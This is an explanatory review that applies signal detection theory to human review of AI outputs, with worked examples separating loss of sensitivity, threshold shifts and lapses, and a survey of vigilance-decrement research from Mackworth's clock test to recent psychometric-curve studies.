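# Does human review of AI outputs lose sensitivity or shift its threshold over time?

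## What sensitivity and threshold mean for a reviewer

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced, such as a code change, a draft diagnosis or a proposed action, and approves or rejects it. Organisations use it to stop errors that the system's developers could not remove beforehand. In some settings the law requires it. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*).

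Reviewers tend to approve more and catch less over a work session or over months, for two possible reasons. They may have become worse at telling flawed work from sound work, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or they may tell the two apart as well as ever but want more evidence of a flaw before rejecting anything, which is a shift of threshold. Researchers have tried to separate these effects in laboratory watch-keeping, airport baggage screening and cancer screening, and the same question now arises for people who review AI-written code, approve the actions of AI agents or moderate content.

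Whether reviewers lose sensitivity or shift their threshold determines which remedies could work. For instance, quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) attribute most of these declines to a change in the inspectors' readiness to call an item faulty. They add that remedies based on this explanation would fail if declining sensitivity were the cause.

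### Review as a detection task

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating sensitivity from threshold. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and its earliest papers dealt with signals in noisy communication channels. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the underlying idea to the psychologist Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement, so people sometimes err because the measurement was wrong, not because they guessed.

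In a review, the signal is a flaw and the response is a rejection. Each decision then has one of four outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Output is flawed | Catch (a "hit") | Miss |
| Output is sound | False rejection (a "false alarm") | Correct approval |

The catch rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. These two rates describe the whole table, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct approval rate is 1 − F.

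The theory assumes that people combine what they notice into one quantity, the strength of the evidence, before they decide. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a walker on a foggy street who hears something like footsteps, catches a trace of perfume and sees a faint outline. The walker uses all three to judge how strong the evidence is that someone is there. A code reviewer does the same with an odd function call and a test that passes too easily. The strength of the evidence varies from case to case, so a flawed output sometimes looks less suspicious than a sound one.

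Two bell curves, one for sound outputs and one for flawed outputs, can show how much evidence of a flaw each kind produces. They lie along a line that runs from "no sign of a flaw" on the left to "obvious flaw" on the right. The curve for flawed outputs sits further right, but the two overlap. The reviewer's threshold is a point on the line, and the reviewer rejects whatever falls to its right. H is the share of the flawed curve beyond that point, and F is the share of the sound curve beyond it. Both rates fall as the threshold moves right and rise as it moves left. H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap less.

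Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The threshold measure, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the reviewer's threshold. Both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z, which is built into spreadsheets, turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. We can't observe the distances between the threshold and the peaks of the two curves, but z lets us calculate them from rejection rates. If a reviewer rejects 84% of flawed outputs and 16% of sound ones, the peak of the flawed curve is one standard deviation to the right of the threshold and the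 peak of the sound curve is one standard deviation to the left. The peaks are therefore two standard deviations apart, and d' is 2.

A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones. A c of 0 means that the reviewer favours neither answer, a positive c means that they lean towards approval, and a negative c means that they lean towards rejection. Vigilance researchers call a rise in c a "conservative" shift. The word can mislead here, because a reviewer who becomes more conservative in this sense approves more outputs.

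Simpler scores, such as the percentage of correct answers, mix sensitivity with threshold. Wixted compares two people in a memory test who must say which faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 50% of the new ones. Both have the same sensitivity (d' = 2.0) and differ only in how readily they say "old". But the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so the percentage of correct answers makes the first person's memory look better.

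In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America described how different radiologists classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the cause turned out to be that they had set different thresholds. Stanislaw and Todorov report that radiologists were then told to read every image once with a low threshold for suspicion, then reread the suspicious ones with a high threshold. People can evidently change their threshold on request, but it is much harder to imagine them changing their sensitivity that way.

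### One fall in the catch rate, three causes

Suppose a reviewer at first rejects 80% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d' is 2.12 and c is 0.22. Later, the reviewer rejects only 60% of flawed outputs. Whether this reflects lower sensitivity, a shifted threshold or both depends on how the false rejection rate changed. The approval rates below assume that 5% of the outputs are flawed.

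| | H | F | d' | c | Approval rate | Flawed share of rejected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 87% | 30% |
| Threshold shift only | 0.60 | 0.03 | 2.12 | 0.81 | 94% | 51% |
| Sensitivity loss only | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 74% | 11% |
| A quarter approved unread | 0.60 | 0.075 | 1.69 | 0.59 | 90% | 30% |

With a threshold shift, the reviewer still sees flaws as well as before but wants more evidence before rejecting an output. The reviewer therefore rejects fewer flawed outputs and fewer sound ones. Few sound outputs are now rejected, and about half of the rejected outputs are flawed.

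If sensitivity falls and c stays the same, the two curves move closer together, but the reviewer leans no further towards approval. The reviewer misses more flaws and also rejects more sound work. Because sound outputs are far more common, the approval rate falls, from 87% to 74%. So when flaws are rare, tiredness or fading skill doesn't explain a rise in approvals if it only reduces sensitivity and leaves c unchanged.

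The last row describes lapses, which are decisions the reviewer makes without examining the output. This reviewer reads three quarters of the outputs as before and approves the rest unread, so H falls to 0.75 × 0.80 and F to 0.75 × 0.10. In general, if reviewers approve a share L of the outputs unread, their observed rates are (1 − L) times the rates for the outputs they read, and their catch rate cannot exceed 1 − L, however skilled they are. This reviewer's sensitivity and threshold when reading have not changed, but the formulas return a lower d' and a higher c, which looks like a moderate loss of sensitivity combined with a moderate shift of threshold.

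Lapses reduce catches and false rejections by the same proportion, so the flawed share of rejected outputs stays at 30%, whereas a threshold shift raises it and a sensitivity loss lowers it. A steady share suggests lapses but doesn't prove them. Landy points out that two observed rates can determine two unknowns, d' and the threshold, but lapses are a third unknown. An attentive reviewer with a d' of 1.69 and a c of 0.59 would produce exactly the figures in the last row. Telling that reviewer apart from one who skips a quarter of the work requires other information, such as the time spent on each item. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that among job candidates who work with an AI assistant, whoever sends the AI's output unread is always the fastest.

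The table also shows that a catch rate alone is little evidence of a reviewer's sensitivity or threshold, since it is 60% in three of the four rows. decidables' *Iso-Bias Curves*, an online tutorial, shows in a graph that any value of c can occur with any catch rate, so estimating c takes both rates. If a team checks its reviewers only on outputs known to be flawed, a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Wixted describes this mistake, testing people on one kind of item and computing a score from it, as surprisingly common in research.

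Approval rates are easier to collect but even less informative, because they also depend on how often the AI makes mistakes. The reviewer at the start of the example would approve 76% of outputs if 20% of them were flawed, 86.5% if 5% were flawed and 90% if none were. So a rise from 76% to 86.5% may mean only that the AI has improved, and a team that observes 90% cannot tell whether its reviewer has stopped reading a quarter of the work or its AI has almost stopped making mistakes. The approval rate can also stay nearly the same while the reviewer gets worse. If 5% of outputs are flawed and H falls to 0.60 while F stays at 0.10, the number of missed flaws doubles, but the approval rate rises only from 86.5% to 87.5%, a change that few teams would notice.

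### What "the threshold did not change" can mean

In that last case, with fewer catches and the same rate of false rejections, whether the threshold has changed depends on how it is measured. By the formulas above, d' has fallen from 2.12 to 1.53 and c has risen from 0.22 to 0.51, so both sensitivity and threshold have changed. Landy measures the threshold from the peak of the sound curve instead of from the midpoint. That distance is −z(F), which is 1.28 before and after, so by this measure the threshold has not moved and the whole decline is a loss of sensitivity.

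The data are the same in both readings, but a steady reviewer means something different in each. Under Landy's measure, a steady reviewer keeps rejecting at the same level of suspicion, whereas under c, they keep the same balance between the two kinds of error. The measures also differ in the table's row for sensitivity loss, where c stays at 0.22 but Landy's measure, the distance from the sound curve, drops from 1.28 to 0.69. By Landy's measure, the reviewer has become more willing to reject.

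Which reading suits a given case depends on what has gone wrong. If the AI's flaws have become subtler but sound outputs look the same as before, only the flawed curve has moved, so a reviewer who keeps to the same standard will show a constant F. Landy makes this argument for experiments that mix strong and weak signals, where the observer cannot know in advance how strong the next signal is and so has to use one threshold for all of them. If tiredness instead makes every judgement noisier while the threshold stays put, both rates drift towards one half and false rejections go up. A study that reports only "c rose" or "bias did not change" therefore leaves out H and F, which a reader needs.

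Of the other measures of the threshold, the oldest in common use is β, the height of the flawed curve at the threshold divided by the height of the sound curve there. Because ln β = c × d', β changes with sensitivity even if c stays the same, which Stanislaw and Todorov give as one reason to prefer c. The choice of measure was still unsettled in 1997, when *Vigilance and Signal Detection Theory*, by See, Warm and colleagues, reported three experiments comparing five threshold measures in watch-keeping tasks.

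Results also depend on what a study counts as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases in which a person's first decision disagreed with the AI, and counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Studies of error detection treat the error as the signal and rejection as the response. Switching from one definition to the other does not change d', but it reverses the sign of c, so "liberal" describes someone who accepts easily in *Beyond AI advice* and someone who rejects easily in a study of error detection.

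All of these formulas assume that both curves are normal distributions and equally wide. Approve-or-reject decisions cannot test either assumption, as Stanislaw and Todorov note. Equal width is the more doubtful one, since some flaws are glaring and others nearly invisible, so flawed outputs may well vary more than sound ones. Suppose the flawed curve is one and a half times as wide. If a reviewer starts at the same rates as before and moves only the threshold until H is 0.60, F will be 0.015. The formula then gives a d' of 2.42, up from 2.12, although the curves have not moved. Asking reviewers for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no helps, because each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold and together they show the shape of the curves.

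A shifting threshold causes the opposite error, in which pooled results suggest a loss of sensitivity that didn't happen. Landy cites experiments in which observers' thresholds changed within a block of trials. If a reviewer with a steady d' of 2.12 spends half the week at a c of −0.5 and the other half at 1.5, the week's pooled H of 0.64 and F of 0.15 give a d' of only 1.40.

### The ideal threshold

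So far a shift towards approval has looked like a fault. It may be the correct response to circumstances. Suppose that a reviewer has looked at an output and must choose. Rejecting it brings the value of a catch if the output is flawed and the cost of a false rejection if it is sound. Approving it brings the value of a correct approval if it is sound and the cost of a miss if it is flawed. The better choice on average is to reject when the odds that the output is flawed, given the evidence, exceed this ratio:

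(value of a correct approval + cost of a false rejection) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

The top line is what is at stake when an output is sound and the bottom line is what is at stake when it is flawed. By Bayes' rule, the odds after looking equal the odds before looking multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is to come from a flawed output than from a sound one. Rearranging gives the ideal value of β, the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach before a rejection is worthwhile:

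β* = [P(sound) / P(flawed)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false rejection) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

Landy derives this rule for any observer, and Peh and colleagues apply it to people who check AI-assisted work. The corresponding threshold is c = ln β* / d'. If the stakes are equal, the second bracket is 1 and only the flaw rate matters. For a reviewer with a d' of 2.12 the rule then gives these figures:

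| Flaw rate | Ideal catch rate | Ideal false rejection rate | Approval rate | Flaws approved per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% | 50% | 72 |
| 20% | 66% | 4% | 83% | 68 |
| 5% | 37% | 0.7% | 97% | 31 |

If an AI improves and its flaw rate falls from 20% to 5%, an ideal reviewer has good reason to let the catch rate drop from 66% to 37%. On a dashboard, this would look as if the reviewer had become much less diligent. But fewer flaws would get through, 31 per 1,000 outputs instead of 68, because the AI produces fewer to begin with.

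Equal stakes are a strong assumption, however, because much review exists to prevent harmful misses. If the stakes on a flawed output are 19 times those on a sound one, they cancel the 19-to-1 odds in favour of soundness at a 5% flaw rate, and the ideal catch rate goes back up to 86%. At the same flaw rate, the starting threshold of 0.22 in the worked example is ideal if the stakes on a flawed output are about 12 times those on a sound one, and the later threshold of 0.81 is ideal if they are about 3.4 times as high. Whether the shift was a mistake depends on which ratio is closer to the truth. That can't be worked out from the reviewer's decisions, so someone has to judge how much harm a miss does.

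Landy describes baggage screeners and radiologists as facing conflicting pressures on their thresholds. Their targets are rare, which favours a high threshold, but a miss can be disastrous, which favours a low one. When experimenters make signals rarer or change the payoffs, observers typically move their thresholds in the right direction, but less than would be ideal. One proposed explanation is that people work with distorted probabilities. Another is that the noise in their evidence does not follow a normal distribution, in which case their behaviour might be ideal after all.

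The two causes of decline are also linked, because c equals ln β* divided by d'. An ideal reviewer who loses sensitivity when the flaw rate is low should therefore raise the threshold as well. With equal stakes, a 5% flaw rate and a d' of 0.95, the ideal reviewer catches fewer than 1% of flaws and approves practically everything, since evidence that weak almost never outweighs the 19 to 1 odds that the output is sound. A reviewer who defers to the AI because they sense that their own judgement has become unreliable is following this logic. A measured shift in threshold may therefore result from a loss of sensitivity.

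### Oversight of AI in these terms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025) explicitly propose studying AI oversight this way in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (*Minds and Machines*). They argue that oversight works only if the overseer reliably detects errors, which for them include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They divide detection into two parts: sensitivity, which is how well people detect errors, and response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either part. The article makes a conceptual argument with examples and does not measure how reviewers change over time.

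The accuracy of a classification can be checked against a fact, but Langer and colleagues stress that someone must choose a standard of fairness before an output can be judged unfair. Until then, catches and false rejections for unfairness are undefined. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same problem in law. Its example is a company that sells an AI system for choosing whom to interview and tests the system's fairness against minimum selection rates it has set for minority groups. It is unclear whether the overseers at a firm that buys the system must accept that test. The standard may also change over time. If it tightens between January and June, a reviewer who judges exactly as before will seem to have lost sensitivity, raised the threshold, or both, when the change was in the ground truth, the independent standard for which outputs are flawed.

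Gaube and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2025 article, build the idea into a wider framework. In their account, an overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants an intervention. For this to work, the cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Hidden or badly displayed cues bring the two curves closer together. Interpretation depends partly on the perceived costs of errors and interventions, which form the second bracket in the formula for β*. The group also mentions productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Such a target raises the cost of a rejection to the reviewer without changing the cost of a miss to the organisation, so it can raise the reviewer's threshold without reducing their ability to detect flaws.

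In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), AI recommendations shifted people's threshold without significantly changing their accuracy. The 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, and others explored the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d') differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present, and their threshold (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people who worked alone. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift.

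In that experiment, Benk and Miller found that thresholds fell between the first ten judgements and the last ten in two of the groups that saw recommendations, but did not change among people who worked alone or without a recommendation. Every group got feedback on the first ten judgements and none on the last ten, so the missing feedback cannot by itself explain the difference. A typical session took 35 minutes, so it seems that working with an AI's recommendations can change how much evidence a person asks for in about half an hour. The signal was a theme and not an AI error, so the lower c does not mean that people became readier to approve what the AI said.

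### Drift within a session and drift over months

A change that appears within half an hour differs from one that builds up over half a year, though both can look the same in a chart of catch rates. Within a session, the AI, its flaw rate and the definition of a flaw normally stay the same, and it is mostly the reviewer who changes, perhaps by getting tired, bored or hurried. The best-known example is the vigilance decrement, in which detections usually start to fall within minutes of beginning a continuous watch. The reviewer may have recovered by the next morning.

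Over months, developers may replace the model, managers may revise the rules, and the reviewer may gain experience, form an opinion of how far to trust the AI, or lose practice in doing the work unaided. A lower flaw rate moves the ideal threshold. Changes in sensitivity over such periods need particularly careful interpretation, because d' depends on both the reviewer and the material under review. If a new model stops making obvious mistakes but still makes subtle ones, d' will fall even if the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

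A decline within each session can also look like a decline over months. If reviewers start each day at an 80% catch rate and end it at 60%, and their employer lengthens their shifts in the spring, their monthly averages will fall even though they review as well on any given morning as they did in January. Analysts cannot distinguish this from a lasting change in the reviewers if the records give only the date of each decision and not its position within the session.

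## Laboratory watch-keeping tasks from 1948 to 2026

Psychologists have studied declines in performance within a session since the 1940s, mostly with laboratory tasks in which a person watches for a rare signal. Correctly reporting a signal corresponds to rejecting a flawed AI output, and a false alarm corresponds to rejecting a sound one.

### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens over the Bay of Biscay for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to stay alert, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a simulated display called the Clock Test. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step each second, except that 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which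 made up 1% of the pointer's 1,200 movements.

Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies report on teams such as tank crews. Researchers have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. It can begin within the first few minutes in very demanding tasks.

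Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University. Watchers who recover after a phone call can't have lost a skill permanently. Their sensitivity may have fallen temporarily, their threshold may have risen, or they may have stopped looking. Mackworth could not determine which from counts of missed signals.

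### The first signal detection studies

Early vigilance researchers paid little attention to false alarms, which they attributed to guessing. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent explained signal detection theory to them. In some studies, false alarms had fallen along with detections, so Broadbent suspected that watchers had become more reluctant to respond rather than less sensitive.

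Two papers by Broadbent and Gregory supported this view. In experiments published in 1965, a light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and participants said whether each flash was the slightly brighter target and how sure they were. Sensitivity (d') showed no sign of falling. Their 1963 paper had reached the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because, as *The vigilance decrement* points out, detections did not fall in that study, so there was no decrement to explain.

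Also in 1963, however, J. Mackworth and Taylor reported that d' fell during the watch when participants looked for a brief pause in a continuously moving clock hand. It fell even in a forced-choice version of the task, where the threshold does not affect the answer.

Jerison and Pickett raised another possibility that year, that watchers sometimes decide not to look. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports no signals and makes no false alarms during the lapse. The formulas then return a lower d' and a higher c, as they did for the reviewer who approved a quarter of the work unread. Lapses could also produce J. Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result, since a person who isn't looking can only guess.

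In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed dozens of experiments and concluded that watchers consistently raise their thresholds over time, and that this often explains the whole fall in detections. Sensitivity fell less often, and by about 20% where the loss was statistically significant.

Signal detection theory describes a rising threshold but doesn't explain it. One explanation is that people at first expect too many signals and respond too often, then cut back until they give roughly as many responses as there are signals. In 1978 Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this account. If Craig is right, much of the decrement comes from learning how rare signals are, and little of it comes from tiredness. An ideal reviewer who learned that flaws were rarer than expected would also raise the threshold, though not necessarily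 by the same amount.

### Speed and memory

In a 1979 paper, Raja Parasuraman concluded from earlier studies and two new experiments that sensitivity (d') falls only if events come quickly and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Swets defined "quickly" as at least one event every 2.5 seconds.

In the first experiment, some participants heard a series of tones and listened for one that was slightly louder, so they had to remember the normal loudness. Others heard bursts of noise and listened for one that contained a tone, so each burst gave them all the information they needed. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Participants rated every sound on a four-point confidence scale, which let Parasuraman estimate d' without relying on a single threshold. Detections and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and speed, but d' fell only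 when participants compared tones from memory at 30 a minute. In the second experiment, which used lights, detections again fell in every version, but d' fell only in the one that relied on memory.

Some review work also relies on a remembered standard, such as when a moderator applies a policy without looking it up. But hardly anyone who reviews code or documents judges a new item every two seconds. On Parasuraman's account, they would mostly raise their thresholds and keep their sensitivity.

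The evidence seemed to change in 1995, when See and colleagues pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. They calculated the effect in each condition as the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last, divided by a measure of random variation in the scores. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, with one outlier near 5. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, including many that were neither fast nor dependent on memory, and they concluded that genuine losses of sensitivity were much more common than researchers had believed.

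Speed still mattered in their results, but its effect depended on the material. For sensory signals that people compared from memory, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For symbols such as letters and digits, it rose to about 0.5 when the task didn't require memory. The predicted loss shrank slightly as the pace increased when people compared symbols from memory, the combination closest to reading code against a remembered specification.

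### The false-alarm floor

Thomson, Besner and Smilek disputed the evidence for lost sensitivity in 2016. They argued that modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that participants make almost no false alarms. A higher threshold should lower both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, but a false alarm rate already close to zero can barely fall. Detections then drop while the false alarm rate stays the same, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

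Suppose a watcher's d' stays at 3.5 while a rising threshold lowers H from 0.80 to 0.60. F must then fall from 0.0039 to 0.0006. With 100 harmless items per period, the expected number of false alarms is 0.4 early on and 0.06 later, so the experimenter will most likely count none in either period. The formula for d' doesn't work when F is zero, because z(0) is infinite. Researchers therefore replace the zero with a small number, commonly half a false alarm, which here gives an F of 0.5/100, or 0.005, in both periods.

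| | H | True F | F after correction | True d' | Measured d' | True c | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.0039 | 0.005 | 3.50 | 3.42 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Late | 0.60 | 0.0006 | 0.005 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 1.50 | 1.16 |

Measured sensitivity drops by 0.59 although true sensitivity has not changed, and the threshold appears to have moved only half as far as it did. With 10,000 harmless items in each period, the experimenter could expect about 39 false alarms early and 6 late, which would be enough to get the correct answer. A team that tests skilled reviewers on a small set of outputs faces the same problem, because a skilled reviewer may not reject any of the sound outputs.

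Many vigilance studies report a different measure of sensitivity, A′, which supposedly does not depend on the shape of the two curves. McCarley and colleagues showed in simulations in 2021 that A′ falls whenever the threshold moves away from neutral, even if d′ stays the same. A measure that adds 0.5 to every count did better there, but no correction can recover a change in false alarms that isn't in the data.

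Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to produce more false alarms. Online participants watched words appear one at a time, every 1.3 seconds for about 12 minutes, and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, each block of 100 words contained 10 targets, such as "cougar", and 90 ordinary nouns. For the other group, lures replaced 10 of the nouns. The lures were animals without four legs, such as "canary". When the researchers counted responses to all the words, sensitivity appeared to fall and the threshold to rise in both groups. When they counted only the responses to targets and lures, the threshold still rose, but sensitivity did not fall.

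Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that a shortage of false alarms distorts measures of both threshold and sensitivity, so it cannot settle the matter in favour of either. The worked case confirms the distortion but doesn't support their position, because the correction makes a real shift in threshold look smaller and produces a false loss of sensitivity.

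Fraulini and colleagues' objection to the lures is stronger. Ordinary nouns, lures and targets each have their own distribution of evidence, so there are three distributions instead of two, and participants may use one threshold to separate nouns from animals and another to separate lures from targets. A d' calculated from targets and lures alone leaves out most of what participants were doing. Fraulini and colleagues also doubted results from participants who could do the task anywhere and with anyone around. They accepted that thresholds shift and may contribute to the decrement, but thought it premature to dismiss losses of sensitivity.

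The same five researchers then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 students (*Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018). Detections fell over time, although they partly recovered after the third of the five blocks. Sensitivity rose in both groups, whether measured by d' or A′, and so did the threshold. Claypoole and colleagues still advise against relying on comparisons with lures alone, although they found no loss of sensitivity in the laboratory.

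### Varying the strength of the signal

A yes-or-no task gives researchers two rates, which is too little to separate sensitivity, threshold and lapses. They can get more information by making some signals stronger than others and plotting how often people respond at each strength. The plot is called a psychometric curve and usually has the shape of an S. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley describe it with a formula that, in terms of review, reads:

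share rejected at strength s = (1 − L) × Φ((s − k) / τ) + L × g

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The threshold k is on the same scale as the strength of the flaw. τ is the amount of noise in the reviewer's judgement, so a higher τ means lower sensitivity. L is the lapse rate, and g is the chance that the reviewer rejects an output during a lapse.

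Suppose a team plants flaws of different strengths among its outputs, and its reviewer starts with k = 2, τ = 1 and no lapses. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| | No flaw (0) | Subtle flaw (2) | Clear flaw (4) | Glaring flaw (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| Higher threshold (k = 3) | 0.1% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Lower sensitivity (τ = 2) | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
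| Lapses (L = 14%, g = 0) | 2% | 43% | 84% | 86% |

The reviewer catches 84% of clear flaws whether the threshold rises, sensitivity falls or lapses occur, so testing with only clear flaws would not show which change had occurred. A higher threshold shifts the curve to the right, and the reviewer misses many more subtle flaws but still catches the glaring ones. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and the reviewer rejects more sound work. Lapses lower the curve's maximum, and the reviewer misses 14% of the flaws that anyone who looked would see.

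### Disagreement over sensitivity

McCarley and Yamani (2021) introduced this method to vigilance research in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. They compared the first and last blocks of a visual task and found evidence of all three changes. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022) applied the method to existing data from a different task, in which participants responded to arrows and had to notice when one was slightly too high or too low. Their commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reports no change in sensitivity.

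*Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) describes online experiments in which people judged whether the gap between two marks was wider than a set value. The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a similar task in which the marks appeared in flickering noise and a new trial began every 1.5 seconds. Both features were supposed to reduce sensitivity over time.

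| Study | Participants | Threshold rose | Lapses rose | Sensitivity fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani | 99 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues | 553 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gyles, McCarley and Yamani | 102 and 192 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* | 356 | Yes | Yes | No |

The studies agree on thresholds and lapses, and only the smallest found a loss of sensitivity. "Unclear" in the table means the data gave no strong evidence either way. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* has a firmer result, because its comparison of statistical models gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. A smaller preregistered replication supports the same conclusion. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) reported in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* that a shifting threshold and lapses accounted for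 most of the decline.

Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that people in McCarley and Yamani's task had to remember a standard, and that their memory of it faded while their perception did not worsen. This explanation fits Parasuraman's findings. But the task in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* also required people to judge gaps against a set value at high speed, and their sensitivity did not decline.

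Whether a study finds a loss of sensitivity may depend more on its statistical model than on its task. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reanalyzes an earlier study and traces its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model. The table of planted flaws shows how such errors can arise. If a model leaves out lapses, it fits a curve with a lowered ceiling by making the slope less steep, which is interpreted as lower sensitivity. The d′ and A′ scores in older experiments don't allow for lapses either. See and colleagues' average effect of 0.73 may therefore include many lapses and shifted thresholds, though nobody can say how many without the original responses.

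Other researchers have tried to solve the false-alarm problem by changing the task. Skinner and Giesbrecht, in *Beyond detection rate* (2025), recommend a task in which images appear one after another, most for 800 milliseconds and one in ten for 1,120. Participants look for the images shown for longer. Detections start to fall within about three minutes, so an experimenter can produce the decrement several times in one session and collect more data on it. False alarms are rare here too, but the experimenter can encourage them by changing the instructions, the rewards or the share of long-duration images.

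In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) report results from a version with images of 1,640 and 2,040 milliseconds. Participants had to answer "short" or "long" every time, so the researchers could distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. Detections and false alarms both fell over time. The criterion, c, rose with an estimated slope more than four times its standard error, while the slope for sensitivity, d', was about the size of its standard error and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Omissions also became more common, but they did not drive the change in c.

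The recent experiments suggest that the decrement comes mainly from a shift in threshold and, to a lesser extent, from lapses. They do not rule out a loss of sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani's result may hold for their task, and a small loss could go undetected in an experiment that lasts only a few minutes.

### Watching numbers instead of lights

Most of these tasks test the senses, whereas reviewing text or code depends on understanding symbols. Experiments on "cognitive" vigilance, in which people identify the signal by meaning or arithmetic, have given very inconsistent results. In a 1984 study by Warm and colleagues, people looked at pairs of digits. Over time, they detected fewer signals when the signal was a pair that differed by no more than one, but more when the pair also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Loeb and colleagues later failed to reproduce this improvement in a complex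 task.

Gyles and colleagues suspect that signal detection theory does not suit some of these tasks. A person who has seen two digits clearly knows whether they differ by one, so mistakes are probably slips or guesses, and a fall in d' may not be meaningful. Other tasks in this group used blurred or crowded characters, so they partly tested eyesight.

They therefore designed a task in which the numbers were easy to see but the right answer was uncertain. Participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers, each showing the activity on one server, and judged whether the set indicated an attack. Normal numbers averaged 490 and attack numbers 510, both with a standard deviation of 20, so a participant could reach a d' of at most 1 from a single number and 2 from a perfect average of all four. One set in five was an attack. The team recruited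 200 people online and analysed data from the 180 who could do the task, comparing the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch.

There was almost no decrement. Detections fell by about one percentage point and false alarms by slightly less. In the fitted model, lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, and people became less likely to report an attack when they lapsed. But on the other trials, the estimated noise in people's averages fell from 8.71 to 7.96, which implies that an attentive participant's d' rose from about 1.51 to 1.56. Each of these effects changed the detection rate by about one percentage point, and they partly cancelled out.

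The threshold did not move, although it did in nearly all the sensory experiments. Gyles and colleagues point out that the instructions gave participants a number, 500, which they could remember. A person who judges brightness or loudness has no such number and must work out a threshold from experience. If this explanation is right, reviewers with explicit written criteria may drift less than reviewers who rely on a feeling that something is wrong. The experiment didn't test this, because everyone received the same instructions.

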